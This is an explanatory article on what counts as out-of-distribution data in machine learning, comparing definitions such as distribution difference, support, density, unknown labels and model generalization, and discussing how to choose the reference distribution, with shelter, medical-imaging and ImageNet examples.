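# What counts as out-of-distribution: reference distributions, partial overlap and the uncertain boundary

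## What out-of-distribution means and why a definition is needed

In machine learning, data are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they do not come from the reference distribution, which is the probability distribution used as the norm for a model. This is usually the distribution behind the model's training data. Data that do come from it are in-distribution (ID). The subject grew out of the practical worry that a classifier returns one of its known labels for any input, however strange. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the predicted digit still had an average probability of 91%.

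Two people can accept the one-line definition and still disagree about whether a particular image, patient or document is OOD. The definition doesn't specify which distribution is the reference, what other distribution the new data might have come from, or how to tell from a single input which one it came from.

### Distributions, samples and shifts

Suppose an animal shelter weighs every animal that comes in, and a small model guesses from the weight alone whether the animal is a cat or a dog. The distribution describes how often each combination of weight and species turns up. The shelter can't observe it directly and has only a sample, say the 1,000 animals of last year. A density, written $p(x)$, gives the probability per kilogram near the weight $x$. For example, if $p(4) = 0.1$, about 2% of animals weigh between 3.9 and 4.1 kg. The support is the range of weights where the density is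 above zero, perhaps from 100 g to 90 kg. An 80 kg mastiff is in the support but at low density, while a 400 kg pony is outside it.

Most of machine learning assumes that training and test data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). At the shelter, this means that every animal is drawn from the same distribution and that one draw carries no information about the next. A litter of five kittens in one box violates independence, while a new intake policy changes the distribution. The i.i.d. assumption justifies using last year's animals to test how the model will do next month. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains that the average error on a large enough i.i.d. sample approaches the error over the whole distribution. If next month's distribution is different, the inference from last year's animals no longer holds.

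A new distribution $q$ can differ from the training distribution $p$ in several ways. Here $x$ is the input and $y$ is the label. The first three rows below use the notation of *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021).

| Kind of shift | From training data to new data | At the shelter |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)\,p(y \mid x) \to q(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ | The shelter stops accepting animals over 20 kg |
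| Label shift | $p(y)\,p(x \mid y) \to q(y)\,p(x \mid y)$ | The share of cats rises from 30% to 60% |
| Concept shift | $p(x)\,p(y \mid x) \to p(x)\,q(y \mid x)$ | Toy dogs replace some of the cats, weight for weight |
| Semantic shift | $q(y) > 0$ for some $y$ outside the known labels | Someone brings in a fox |

Covariate shift and label shift are easy to confuse because both change the distribution of weights. But label shift also changes the probability that an animal of a given weight is a cat, which covariate shift by definition leaves fixed. Suppose the density at 5 kg is 0.2 among cats and 0.05 among dogs. If 30% of the animals are cats, a 5 kg animal is a cat with probability 0.06/(0.06 + 0.035), or 63%. If 60% are cats, the probability is 86%. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives a medical example. A cough may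 normally be weak evidence of pneumonia, but during an epidemic the probability of pneumonia given a cough can rise substantially, even though the disease produces the same symptoms.

Papers use these names differently. Tamang and colleagues define semantic shift as any change in $p(y \mid x)$, which would include the toy dogs. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use the arrival of a new class as an example of label shift, whereas the method of Lipton and colleagues requires every label in the new data to occur in training. Work on detection mostly uses the narrow sense of semantic shift in the table, a true label outside the known set.

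### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and coping with them

The term OOD is used for two research problems. OOD detection aims to flag inputs that come from a different distribution, while OOD generalization aims to predict correctly on them. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) define OOD generalization as the problem of finding the model with the lowest expected loss on the test distribution when $P_{tr}(X,Y) \neq P_{te}(X,Y)$, where the subscripts stand for training and test.

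The goals of detecting out-of-distribution inputs and generalizing to them can conflict on the same input. If a model trained on daytime pictures is given a street photograph taken at night, a detector is right to raise an alarm and a classifier is right to find the pedestrian, but a system that raises the alarm gets no benefit from the classifier's correct answer. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to reconcile them: detection should catch the inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". For an ordinary image classifier, that mostly means new classes. For a high-risk medical classifier, it may mean any departure from the training data, including a covariate shift that the model might well have handled correctly. Comparing distributions therefore can't settle whether an alarm on a slightly unusual scan is a success,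 because that depends on what the classifier is used for.

Some evaluations test covariate shift and unknown categories separately. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of scanned documents, describes a test set for each. The covariate shift set holds 1,002 documents that belong to the known categories but come from a different source, and a classifier should label them. The other set holds documents of types outside those categories, which a classifier should reject.

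Detectors give each input a score. The baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel uses the largest class probability in the classifier's output and treats a low value as a sign of an OOD input. Other methods measure how far a new input lies from the training data in feature space. Feature space is the trained model's internal numerical representation of inputs, typically the activations in the layer just before the final classification.

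Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input. If two OOD inputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and two ID inputs score 0.5 and 0.1, the OOD input has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A detector that guesses at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUROC of 1.

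An AUROC depends on the pair of distributions being compared as well as on the detector. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a part-of-speech tagger on newspaper text and applied the same baseline to words from two other sources. The AUROC was 0.80 for tweets and 0.61 for weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire. Similarity in the ordinary sense doesn't fully determine the result, because feature space keeps only what was useful in training. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used it to detect dogs. A feature-distance method reached an AUROC of 0.537. People can easily tell cats from dogs, but the training task didn't require features that distinguish them, so the two overlapped in feature space.

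### From two distributions to one input

"The test distribution differs from the training distribution" describes two distributions, but people who deploy models mostly want to know whether a particular input is out-of-distribution. Many i.i.d. draws provide a lot of information about their distribution, but a single draw provides rather little.

A distribution can change without any single input looking unusual. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a hospital trains a model in August on X-rays from the previous year, of which 0.1% show pneumonia. In January the unchanged model flags 5% of a week's patients as having pneumonia. Taken together, the week's X-rays are good evidence that the distribution has changed, but any one of them might have appeared the year before.

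A calculation makes the same point more sharply. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, take a reference distribution $N(0,1)$, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD data from $N(0,\varepsilon^2)$, a much narrower bell curve in the same place. The average log density of data under the reference is

$$\mathbb{E}\log p(X) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi - \begin{cases} 1/2 & \text{for ID data} \\ \varepsilon^2/2 & \text{for OOD data.} \end{cases}$$

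With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this comes to about −1.42 for the ID data and −0.92 for the OOD data. The OOD data look *more* typical of the reference than the ID data do because they cluster around its peak. Anyone could tell the distributions apart by their spread given a thousand values, but a single value such as 0.05 has a reference density of about 0.40, which doesn't suggest that it is OOD.

Even with the reference fixed, whether that value looks OOD depends on the alternative distribution, the one that OOD data are supposed to come from. If the alternative is the narrow curve, the value's density is about 3.5, nearly nine times its density under the reference. If the alternative is instead $N(5,1)$, a bell curve centred on 5, the value's density under the reference is some 200,000 times its density under the alternative.

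Low density is also an unreliable sign that a point is out-of-distribution. About two in a thousand draws from $N(0,1)$ land more than 3.1 from zero, where the density is low, yet they are in-distribution by construction. Zhang and Wischik accept density as a reasonable test for outliers, meaning points that are improbable under the reference distribution, but argue that OOD detection is a different problem because it involves a second distribution.

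Formal statements of the task handle that second distribution in different ways. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), test images come from a mixture of a reference $P$ and a specific alternative $Q$, and the problem is to tell which of them produced a given image. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) presents a more general hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that $x$ came from $P$, and the alternative is that it came from some member of a family $\mathcal{Q}$. The detector computes a statistic $\phi(x)$ and rejects $P$ when it falls below a threshold. This generality becomes a problem if the family is broad enough to include a narrow distribution around every point, because every input then fits some member of the family better than it fits $P$.

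*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes a common practice that leaves out the alternative. It defines an in-distribution domain that comprises all instances drawn from the training distribution, and the monitor should output 0 inside that domain and 1 outside. This works well enough for the pony at the shelter, but it works badly for a bell curve, which puts some density on every number. Any value could be a draw from the curve, so on a literal reading the domain is the whole line and nothing is OOD.

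### What depends on the verdict

The most direct consequence is abstention. Yang and colleagues mention a food classifier that should refuse selfies, and a driving system that should hand control to the driver when it meets a scene unlike anything in training. Hodge and colleagues add that an alarm may trigger a safe fallback mode, and later an update of the data or the model. They want the requirement on a detector to specify a false positive rate at a stated true positive rate. Nobody can check such a requirement without first deciding which inputs count as positives. Abstaining on OOD inputs also differs from abstaining on mistakes. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* points out that the standard OOD evaluation depends only on the task and the training data, not on the monitored model, so a perfect OOD monitor may reject inputs that the model would have got right and pass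 others that it gets wrong.

Benchmark scores also depend on how OOD is defined. Yu and colleagues note that a random split of one dataset measures ID generalization. A claim about OOD generalization needs test data that differ from the training data in a known way. In detection, methods are scored against "ID" and "OOD" labels, which can be wrong. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* found that several later studies had used receipts and business cards as OOD documents, although the dataset's "budget" category contains receipts and its "resume" category contains business cards. A detector that correctly treated a receipt as ID would therefore have been marked wrong. The dataset's creators had never published definitions of the categories, so the later researchers had no way to know about the overlap.

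Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, complained that without a standard problem definition it was unclear whether anyone could rely on these detectors. Each paper still has to supply its own definition. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026), a study of how image networks represent concepts, uses the term in a strictly semantic sense. It counts pictures of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art, as OOD because the ImageNet training set has no class for them, even if similar visual features did occur in training. Under a definition based on input densities, the same pictures might count as in-distribution.

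In safety testing, engineers specify an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which they claim a system is safe. Hodge and colleagues stress that the claim holds only inside this domain. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain, so the safety case doesn't cover it. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the model may not have learned it from only a few training images. That sign is in-distribution (ID) relative to the domain and OOD relative to the model. An engineer who reports only "ID" or "OOD" hides the most important fact, that the safety claim covers a sign the model may be unable to read.

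So a bare verdict is incomplete. Suppose a shelter worker puts a 6 kg animal on the scale and calls it OOD. To know what she means, one would have to ask for:

- the definition she has in mind, such as an unknown species or an improbable weight;
- the reference, which might be last year's intake or all the pets in the region;
- the alternative, for instance foxes, or else underfed dogs;
- her treatment of overlap, given that cats, small dogs and foxes can all weigh 6 kg;
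- the threshold at which a suspicious score becomes a "yes".

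## Choosing among the definitions

The shelter worker who called a 6 kg animal OOD could have been using any of several definitions. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) points out that the term has no generally agreed precise definition and that authors often leave theirs implicit. Five definitions are in common use. In the table below, $p$ is the reference distribution, $q$ is the distribution behind the new data, and $\mathcal{Y}_{ID}$ is the set of labels the model knows.

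| Definition | Data are OOD if | Object of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference in distribution | $q \neq p$ | A whole distribution |
| Outside the support | $p(x) = 0$ | A single input |
| Low density | $p(x) < \tau$ | A single input |
| Unknown label | $y \notin \mathcal{Y}_{ID}$ | An input and its true label |
| Beyond generalization | $x \notin G$ | An input, for a given model and use |

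Somebody has to choose the threshold $\tau$. $G$ stands for the inputs on which the model can predict well and its operators want it to predict.

### Any difference in distribution

*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) gives the broadest definition, $p_{train}(x) \neq p_{ood}(x)$, and divides OOD data further by whether $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Sinha and colleagues apply the same idea to inputs and labels together, so a test set is OOD whenever its joint distribution differs from the training set's. Neither definition sets a minimum size for the difference. If the share of cats at the shelter rises from 30% to 30.1%, all of next month's animals are OOD, even a cat that weighs exactly as much as one of last year's.

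Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, call this definition "difference-in-distribution" and criticize it because they worry that people will believe they have made progress on OOD data when the progress holds only in limited cases. For example, a team that makes a classifier robust to blur has tested it on data with $q \neq p$, and can truthfully report better results on OOD data. But the team has learned nothing about foxes at the shelter or X-rays from a new hospital, which also satisfy $q \neq p$.

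Farquhar and Gal distinguish four types of OOD data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Going by the names, blurred copies of the training photographs would come from a transformed distribution, and new photographs of the same categories from another source would come from a related one. Inputs of a kind that the reference excludes would come from a complement distribution, and artificially generated inputs from a synthetic one. Their paper also gives researchers a template for describing the scope of the shift they considered. In that spirit, "robust to OOD data" might become "robust to 15 kinds of image corruption, with the categories unchanged", so that readers can see that new categories weren't tested.

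### Support and density

Some differences in distribution are much harder to correct than others. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a paper on a family of interpretable statistical models, distinguishes two ways sampling can produce an OOD problem. The sample may cover only a restricted domain $\Omega_s$ inside the population's domain $\Omega_0$, or it may cover the full domain with a distorted density. At the shelter, the sample is restricted if nobody ever weighed a dog over 20 kg, and distorted if the staff weighed only a random half of these dogs. In the distorted case, an analyst can count every heavy dog twice, which is a simple form of the importance reweighting that Sinha and colleagues mention as the most elementary remedy for covariate shift. Reweighting can't help in the restricted case, because the sample contains no heavy dogs.

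It is useful to know whether an input lies outside the support, but a finite sample doesn't show where the support ends. If the heaviest of last year's 1,000 animals weighed 62 kg, a 63 kg animal is probably still inside. The support of a bell curve is unbounded, so no value lies outside it.

Replacing $p(x) = 0$ with $p(x) < \tau$ gives even a bell curve a boundary, but it also labels rare genuine draws OOD. This is fine when the goal is to find outliers. Yang and colleagues treat outlier detection as a separate task, in which "in-distribution" means the majority of the observations, and mention dataset cleaning as an application. Someone cleaning a dataset may well want to look at the oddest 1% of observations regardless of where they came from.

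### Labels and limits of the model

For most machine learning tasks, Yang and colleagues say that "distribution" should mean the distribution of labels. They state this in words and in a formula, and the two don't quite match. In words, OOD samples should have no labels in common with the training data. The formula is $P(Y) \neq P'(Y)$, which also holds if the share of cats rises from 30% to 60% and no new species arrives. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for detection methods, use a formula that fits the words:

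$$\mathcal{Y}_{OOD} = \{y \mid y \notin \mathcal{Y}_{ID}\}.$$

One example is a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. "Airplane" and "bird" are among its known labels, while "apple" and "mountain" are out-of-distribution.

Yang and colleagues also define out-of-distribution inputs as those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Whether a model "cannot" generalize depends on the particular model, and two models trained on the same data may differ. The "does not want to" part is a decision by the people who run the model. For example, the designers of a game-playing agent may never have meant it to work in another environment. For such an agent, Yang and colleagues replace the label formula with $P(X) \neq P'(X)$, so that any change in the input distribution counts. They apply the same formula to a high-risk medical classifier and privacy-sensitive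 uses, though they call research on detecting covariate shift controversial.

When the definition refers to the model, an input can be OOD even if the training data covers it well. In a variant of the traffic-sign example from Hodge and colleagues, the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score, but the resulting model hadn't learned one of the signs. Hodge and colleagues count that sign as OOD relative to the model, although the gap comes from how the model was built and not from missing data. Sinha and colleagues similarly separate distribution shift from a model's "domain of competence", which may exclude rare inputs even when $P_{test} = P_{train}$.

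### A definition that allows no overlap

Zhang and colleagues found no mathematical definition of OOD data in earlier work, including the theoretical papers, and so proposed one. Their Definition 1 concerns two distributions over pairs of an input and a label. The distribution $\mathcal{D}_{OOD}$ is OOD with respect to $\mathcal{D}_{ID}$ if for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1 there is a region $D$ such that

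$$P_{OOD}(D) > \delta \quad \text{and} \quad P_{ID}(D) < \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } \varepsilon > 0.$$

Here $P_{OOD}(D)$ is the probability that a draw from $\mathcal{D}_{OOD}$ lands in the region. The region's ID probability, $P_{ID}(D)$, must be zero, because the definition fixes the region before $\varepsilon$, which makes $P_{ID}(D)$ a single number smaller than every positive number. Zhang and colleagues describe it as arbitrarily small.

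This makes the definition much stricter than it looks. Take $\delta_n = 1 - 1/n$ for $n = 2, 3, 4, \dots$, let $D_n$ be a region that satisfies the definition for $\delta_n$, and let $A$ be the union of all these regions. Then

$$P_{ID}(A) \le \sum_n P_{ID}(D_n) = 0, \qquad P_{OOD}(A) \ge P_{OOD}(D_n) > 1 - \tfrac{1}{n} \ \text{ for every } n.$$

The second inequality implies that $P_{OOD}(A) = 1$. A single region therefore contains all of the OOD probability and none of the ID probability, which means the two distributions are mutually singular. Letting the region depend on $\varepsilon$ doesn't weaken the requirement. For each $n$, one could then pick a region with OOD probability above $1 - 2^{-n}$ and ID probability below $2^{-n}$. The set of points that belong to infinitely many of these regions would again have OOD probability 1 and ID probability 0.

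If a distribution has any overlap of positive mass with the reference, it isn't OOD. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 images in a stream show cars and the other is an ordinary draw from the reference dataset of animals. A region with no ID probability can hold at most 99.9% of the stream, so no region works for $\delta = 0.9995$ and the stream isn't OOD. Normal distributions fail for every $\delta$ because they have positive density on the whole line. For example, neither $N(0,1)$ nor $N(1000,1)$ is OOD with respect to the other, although in practice a single value is enough to tell which one it came from.

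Definition 1 is also lenient in a surprising way, because it applies to pairs of inputs and labels. If we swap the labels "cat" and "dog" on photographs of cats and dogs whose original labels are beyond doubt, every pair in the new distribution had probability zero in the old one. The new distribution is therefore OOD, even though the photographs are the same and a detector given only the photographs could not detect the change.

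The definition comes with an objective for detectors, the "open space risk". If $a$ is the share of OOD data that a detector accepts as ID and $b$ is the share of ID data that it accepts, the risk is $a/(a+b)$. A detector that accepts 1% of the OOD data and 99% of the ID data has a risk of 0.01. A detector that accepts none of the OOD data and 0.1% of the ID data has a risk of 0, so it scores better, even though rejecting 99.9% of the ID data makes it nearly useless in practice. Zhang and colleagues also say that the underlying task should count, and that researchers more often use measures such as AUROC.

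Zhang and colleagues' benchmark follows a different rule from Definition 1. In its full-spectrum setting, the ID test data include images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, artificially corrupted in 15 ways at five severities each. Zhang and colleagues count these images as ID because their labels still belong to the known set, and say that a classifier should recognize a blurry dog as a dog. Under Definition 1, a blurry dog is ID only if the reference distribution has some probability of producing photographs that are just as blurry. If all the reference photographs are sharp, the blurred dogs are OOD because they all lie in a region that contains no reference photographs.

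The benchmark can be built without settling which of these is true of ImageNet, because labels determine which images count as OOD and which are removed from the OOD set. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,305 images from a collection of scenes because their content overlapped with the known categories. In practice, the benchmark uses the unknown-label definition, and Definition 1 describes an ideal case in which the distributions do not overlap.

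### Tying OOD to meaning

Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, make the main argument for deciding what counts as OOD by labels and meaning. Many differences between images come from the camera or the compression software, and users want a model to cope with those. An alarm is useful when the meaning changes, for instance when the picture shows an unknown kind of object. They conclude that OOD detection is well motivated only for semantic shifts, and only once somebody has stated the context.

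The context matters because it determines which aspects of an image are semantic. Ahmed and Courville use the example of a kitchen with a bed in the middle. This is an anomaly for a model that classifies scenes, but a model that recognizes objects should simply identify the bed. Requiring the object model to be less confident because beds aren't usually in kitchens would mean requiring it to be biased.

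Researchers often test detectors by taking an object classifier and using an entirely different dataset, such as photographs of house numbers, as the OOD data. One criticism of this test is that low-level image statistics are enough to tell such datasets apart, and Ahmed and Courville found that trivial baselines did reasonably well. They recommend training a classifier with one category left out, using that category as the anomaly, and repeating this for each category. For finer distinctions, they propose sets of 12 kinds of hound or six kinds of spider. Much the same problem arises in a biologist's identification tool, which should refer a new species to an expert instead of naming a similar known one.

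The weak point is that "semantic" has no rigorous definition. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* uses "semantic shifts" for certain transformations that leave the label *unchanged*, nearly the opposite of how Yang and colleagues use the phrase. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 diverse categories, Zhang and colleagues found it hard to sort OOD datasets into near and far by meaning, so they sorted them by how well detectors performed on them. Ahmed and Courville themselves allow for intermediate cases. For example, a liger, the offspring of a lion and a tiger, should make a classifier that knows only lions and tigers split its confidence evenly.

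Industrial inspection, which Yang and colleagues list under anomalies without semantic shift, is a harder case for Ahmed and Courville. A scratched gearwheel is still a gearwheel, but the inspector wants an alarm. Ahmed and Courville could reply that the scratch *is* semantic in the context of inspection. That seems right, but then "semantic" means whatever matters for the task, and somebody still has to write down what matters. A classifier's list of labels does this fairly well if each label is clearly defined, but the word "semantic" gives little guidance for tasks without such a list.

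### Five cases

Suppose a classifier has learned the labels "cat" and "dog" from sharp photographs, and that the dogs belong to ten breeds. The reference is the distribution of those photographs. The table applies the definitions to five cases:

- a blurred photograph of a dog, from a camera that blurs everything;
- a dog of an eleventh breed, from a breeder who keeps no other;
- an airplane, from a camera at an airport;
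- a hairless cat, which is a rare but genuine draw from the reference;
- a batch of very typical photographs, from a supplier who discards all the others.

Two of the definitions apply only to whole distributions, and for these the verdict is about the source of the images.

| Case | Any difference | Outside the support | Low density | Unknown label | Beyond generalization | Definition 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
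| Blurred dog | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on model and use | Yes |
| Unseen breed | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No | Depends on model and use | Unclear |
| Airplane | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rare genuine cat | No | No | Yes | No | Depends on model and use | No |
| Typical batch | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

The airplane is the only case on which all the definitions agree, but that doesn't make it easy to detect. A cat-dog classifier only has to learn the features that distinguish cats from dogs. *Position*, a paper that argues against using supervised classifiers for OOD detection, warns that such a classifier may confidently misclassify an airplane that happens to have those features.

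The unseen breed is unclear in three columns because a photograph of an eleventh breed might also pass for a known breed or a crossbreed. Nobody can settle that without detailed knowledge of the distribution of dog photographs. The label column looks more certain, but its answer depends on the choice of labels. If the classifier had learned ten breeds instead of "dog", the new breed would have an unknown label, and the same photograph would be OOD by Definition 1. Ahmed and Courville's test with hound dogs is of this kind.

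The density definition labels the hairless cat OOD, even though the cat came from the reference distribution and so is not literally out of distribution. A clinic that uses the model might still want a person to check the photograph. The generalization definition gives the clinic a better reason to do so, since it depends on whether the model gets such cats right. How to turn a model's errors into a boundary is a separate problem.

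The typical batch is OOD only under the broadest definition, because each photograph in it is unremarkable. For comparison, suppose a slightly loaded die shows a six with probability 0.2 and each other number with probability 0.16. The most probable sequence of 20 rolls is then 20 sixes, but anyone who saw it would suspect a different die, because on average only four rolls in 20 are sixes. A comment on *the highest probability outcome can be out of distribution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that people call something OOD when it is unlikely enough that another explanation, such as a cheating player, becomes more probable. On this reading, the supplier's batch is suspicious for the same reason as the 20 sixes, and one photograph from it is no more suspicious than one six.

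### Which definition suits which job

Difference in distribution is the right definition for someone who has a batch of new data and wants to know whether last year's test results still apply. Sinha and colleagues note that the language of distribution shift is well suited to population-level quantities such as a model's expected loss. But the shelter can't use this definition to decide what to do with the next animal. Someone deciding whether to collect more data or reweight the old data needs the support definition, even if they can only guess where the support ends. The density definition works for choosing which records a person should review.

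The unknown-label definition is easier to use for scoring detectors than the others, because human annotators can check each image without estimating a density or running a model. But a detector that scores well on this test may still accept a blurred scan that a hospital would want to reject. For the alarm in a deployed system, the hospital needs the generalization definition, with the model and refusal policy specified. The set $G$ then has to change whenever the developers retrain the model, so a list of OOD examples can go out of date even if the patients haven't changed.

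Definition 1 is mostly useful in theory. Applied to inputs alone, it identifies the pairs of distributions for which a perfect detector exists in principle. That detector raises an alarm exactly when an input falls in the region $A$. The definition is a poor test for real data because a finite sample can't show that two distributions don't overlap.

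## Choosing the reference distribution

Most definitions of OOD start from a reference distribution and leave the user to supply one. People usually supply "the training distribution", but this phrase can mean at least four things. At the animal shelter, it could mean:

- the training sample, which is the 1,000 animals that the staff weighed last year;
- the population, which is all the animals that might have come in under last year's conditions;
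- the collection procedure, for example "weigh each animal on arrival and write down the species", which the staff could repeat next year or in another town;
- the intended conditions of use, which are the animals the shelter wants the model to handle, perhaps including those at a second site that opens in spring.

A dog that bites belongs to the population, but the procedure never produces one if the staff never weigh such dogs. An animal at the second site falls under the intended use, although nobody collected data there.

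### Why the training sample can't be the reference

Treated as a distribution, a sample of $n$ points puts probability $1/n$ on each of them and none anywhere else. If the population has a density, a fresh draw has probability zero of landing exactly on one of those points, so every new input lies outside the support. The sample does no better under Definition 1, the strict definition that allows no overlap. Let $D$ be everything except the $n$ training points. Then

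$$P_{population}(D) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P_{sample}(D) = 0,$$

so the population is OOD with respect to a sample of itself.

Rounding helps a little. If the shelter's scale rounds to 100 g, many new cats will match a weight from last year. But if last year's dogs included one of 41.6 kg and none of 41.7 kg, a new dog of 41.6 kg is ID and one of 41.7 kg is OOD, which is absurd. Rounding doesn't help with photographs, because a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers and a new photograph will practically never match an old one in all of them.

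A more generous rule would count everything between the training points as ID. This region is their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. The rule works for a single measurement. The hull of last year's weights is the range from the lightest animal to the heaviest, and a new animal falls inside it with probability 999/1001, or 99.8%. But with 3,072 independent measurements, the probability that a new point falls within the observed range on every one is $(999/1001)^{3072}$, about 0.2%. The hull is smaller than the box formed by those ranges, so the probability of falling inside it is even lower. Pixels are far from independent, so this number is only an illustration, but *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* cites a 2021 result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that in high-dimensional spaces such as images, new data almost never fall inside the hull of the training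 data.

The same paper concludes that only the training data are "unambiguously ID". Researchers only need to classify other data, so by convention they count the test split that comes with a dataset as ID.

Detectors do use the training sample, but with a tolerance. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, built a detector for text generators such as translation models. It averages the model's next-word probabilities over a whole output and measures how far this average is from the nearest one in a reference set of training examples. They set the threshold so that at least 80% of the ID data pass, which means that up to a fifth of genuine ID inputs may fail. The sample thus serves as evidence about the population. Another version of the detector, for users without a reference set, compares the probabilities with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, so the two versions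 can classify the same output differently.

### Verdicts that reverse

The benchmark of Zhang and colleagues uses CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred categories, each as an OOD set for classifiers trained on the other. A CIFAR-100 picture of an apple is therefore OOD for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and ID for one trained on CIFAR-100. Zhao, Cao and Lin note in *Out-of-distribution Detection by Cross-class Vicinity Distribution of In-distribution Data* that whether a sample is OOD depends on the in-distribution dataset, so a sample that is OOD for one dataset could be ID for another. If the reference were all small photographs of everyday things, both datasets would be ID.

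The choice of reference distribution also affects a detector's AUROC. Suppose we pair CIFAR-10 images with CIFAR-100 images, and a detector gives the CIFAR-100 image the higher OOD score in 90% of pairs. Its AUROC is 0.9 with CIFAR-10 as the reference, but the same scores would give an AUROC of 0.1 with CIFAR-100 as the reference.

With two datasets the reversal is easy to accept, because each image belongs to only one of them. It is more troubling when an input belongs to several candidate references at once. Suppose hospital A, which mostly treats soldiers, scans the brain of an 88-year-old woman and finds marked shrinkage. The hospital shares a mobile scanner with several nursing homes. An analyst calls a scan OOD if fewer than 1% of the scans in the reference show at least this much shrinkage, which is a simple variant of the low-density definition. With some made-up but plausible shares,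 the verdicts are:

| Reference | Scans with at least this much shrinkage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 2% | ID |
| Adults at hospital A | 0.05% | OOD |
| Scans from this machine | 15% | ID |

The woman is an adult, a patient at hospital A, and a person scanned on this machine. All three verdicts are correct, and asking which group she belongs to doesn't help us choose between them.

Philosophers of probability know this as the reference class problem. To estimate the chance that a man who smokes and runs marathons will live to 80, an insurer could look at all men, at smokers, or at smokers who run marathons, and each class gives a different frequency. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem isn't confined to the view of probabilities as frequencies, as many had thought. Part of his answer was to treat every probability as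 conditional, the probability of $A$ given $B$. The insurer's three numbers then don't contradict each other, because each has a different $B$. But Hájek conceded that this leaves open which number a person should act on.

"OOD relative to $p$" resolves the conflict between the three verdicts on the scan in the same way and leaves the same question open. The narrowest class available resembles the patient most closely, but it may be too small to use as the reference. The class of 88-year-old women whom hospital A scanned on this machine, for example, may contain only her, and a reference with one member has the same defect as the bare training sample.

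Differences between hospitals and machines show up in real scans. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, mention earlier work in which a classifier identified the source dataset of a brain scan with 71.5% accuracy. Both the patients and the scanners can differ between datasets, so that figure alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Repeating a procedure

A collection procedure looks like a good compromise because it is written down and anyone can follow it to produce fresh data. The best-known test of whether following the procedure reproduces the distribution dates from 2019, and its accuracy figures are for models from that time or earlier.

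Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by following the original instructions as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they searched Flickr for images uploaded in a similar period and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to pick out the ones that showed the named object. The share of workers who picked an image is its *selection frequency*. The researchers chose 10,000 new images so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original images.

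Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 83% to 72%, and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. With 10,000 images, chance would shift accuracy by about one point in either direction. Overfitting was another possible explanation, since researchers had spent years tuning models on the old test images. If so, the newest models would be expected to have gained little on the new images. Instead, each additional point on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the old and new distributions probably differed, and called the originals "astonishingly hard" to replicate.

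They also drew three test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates. All the images had correct labels, and workers selected them more than 70% of the time on average.

| How the images were chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Ten highest frequencies per category | 0.93 | +2.1 |

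A written procedure such as "correctly labelled Flickr photographs that most workers accept" doesn't specify a single distribution, because it fits all three sets even though average accuracy varies between them by about 14 points.

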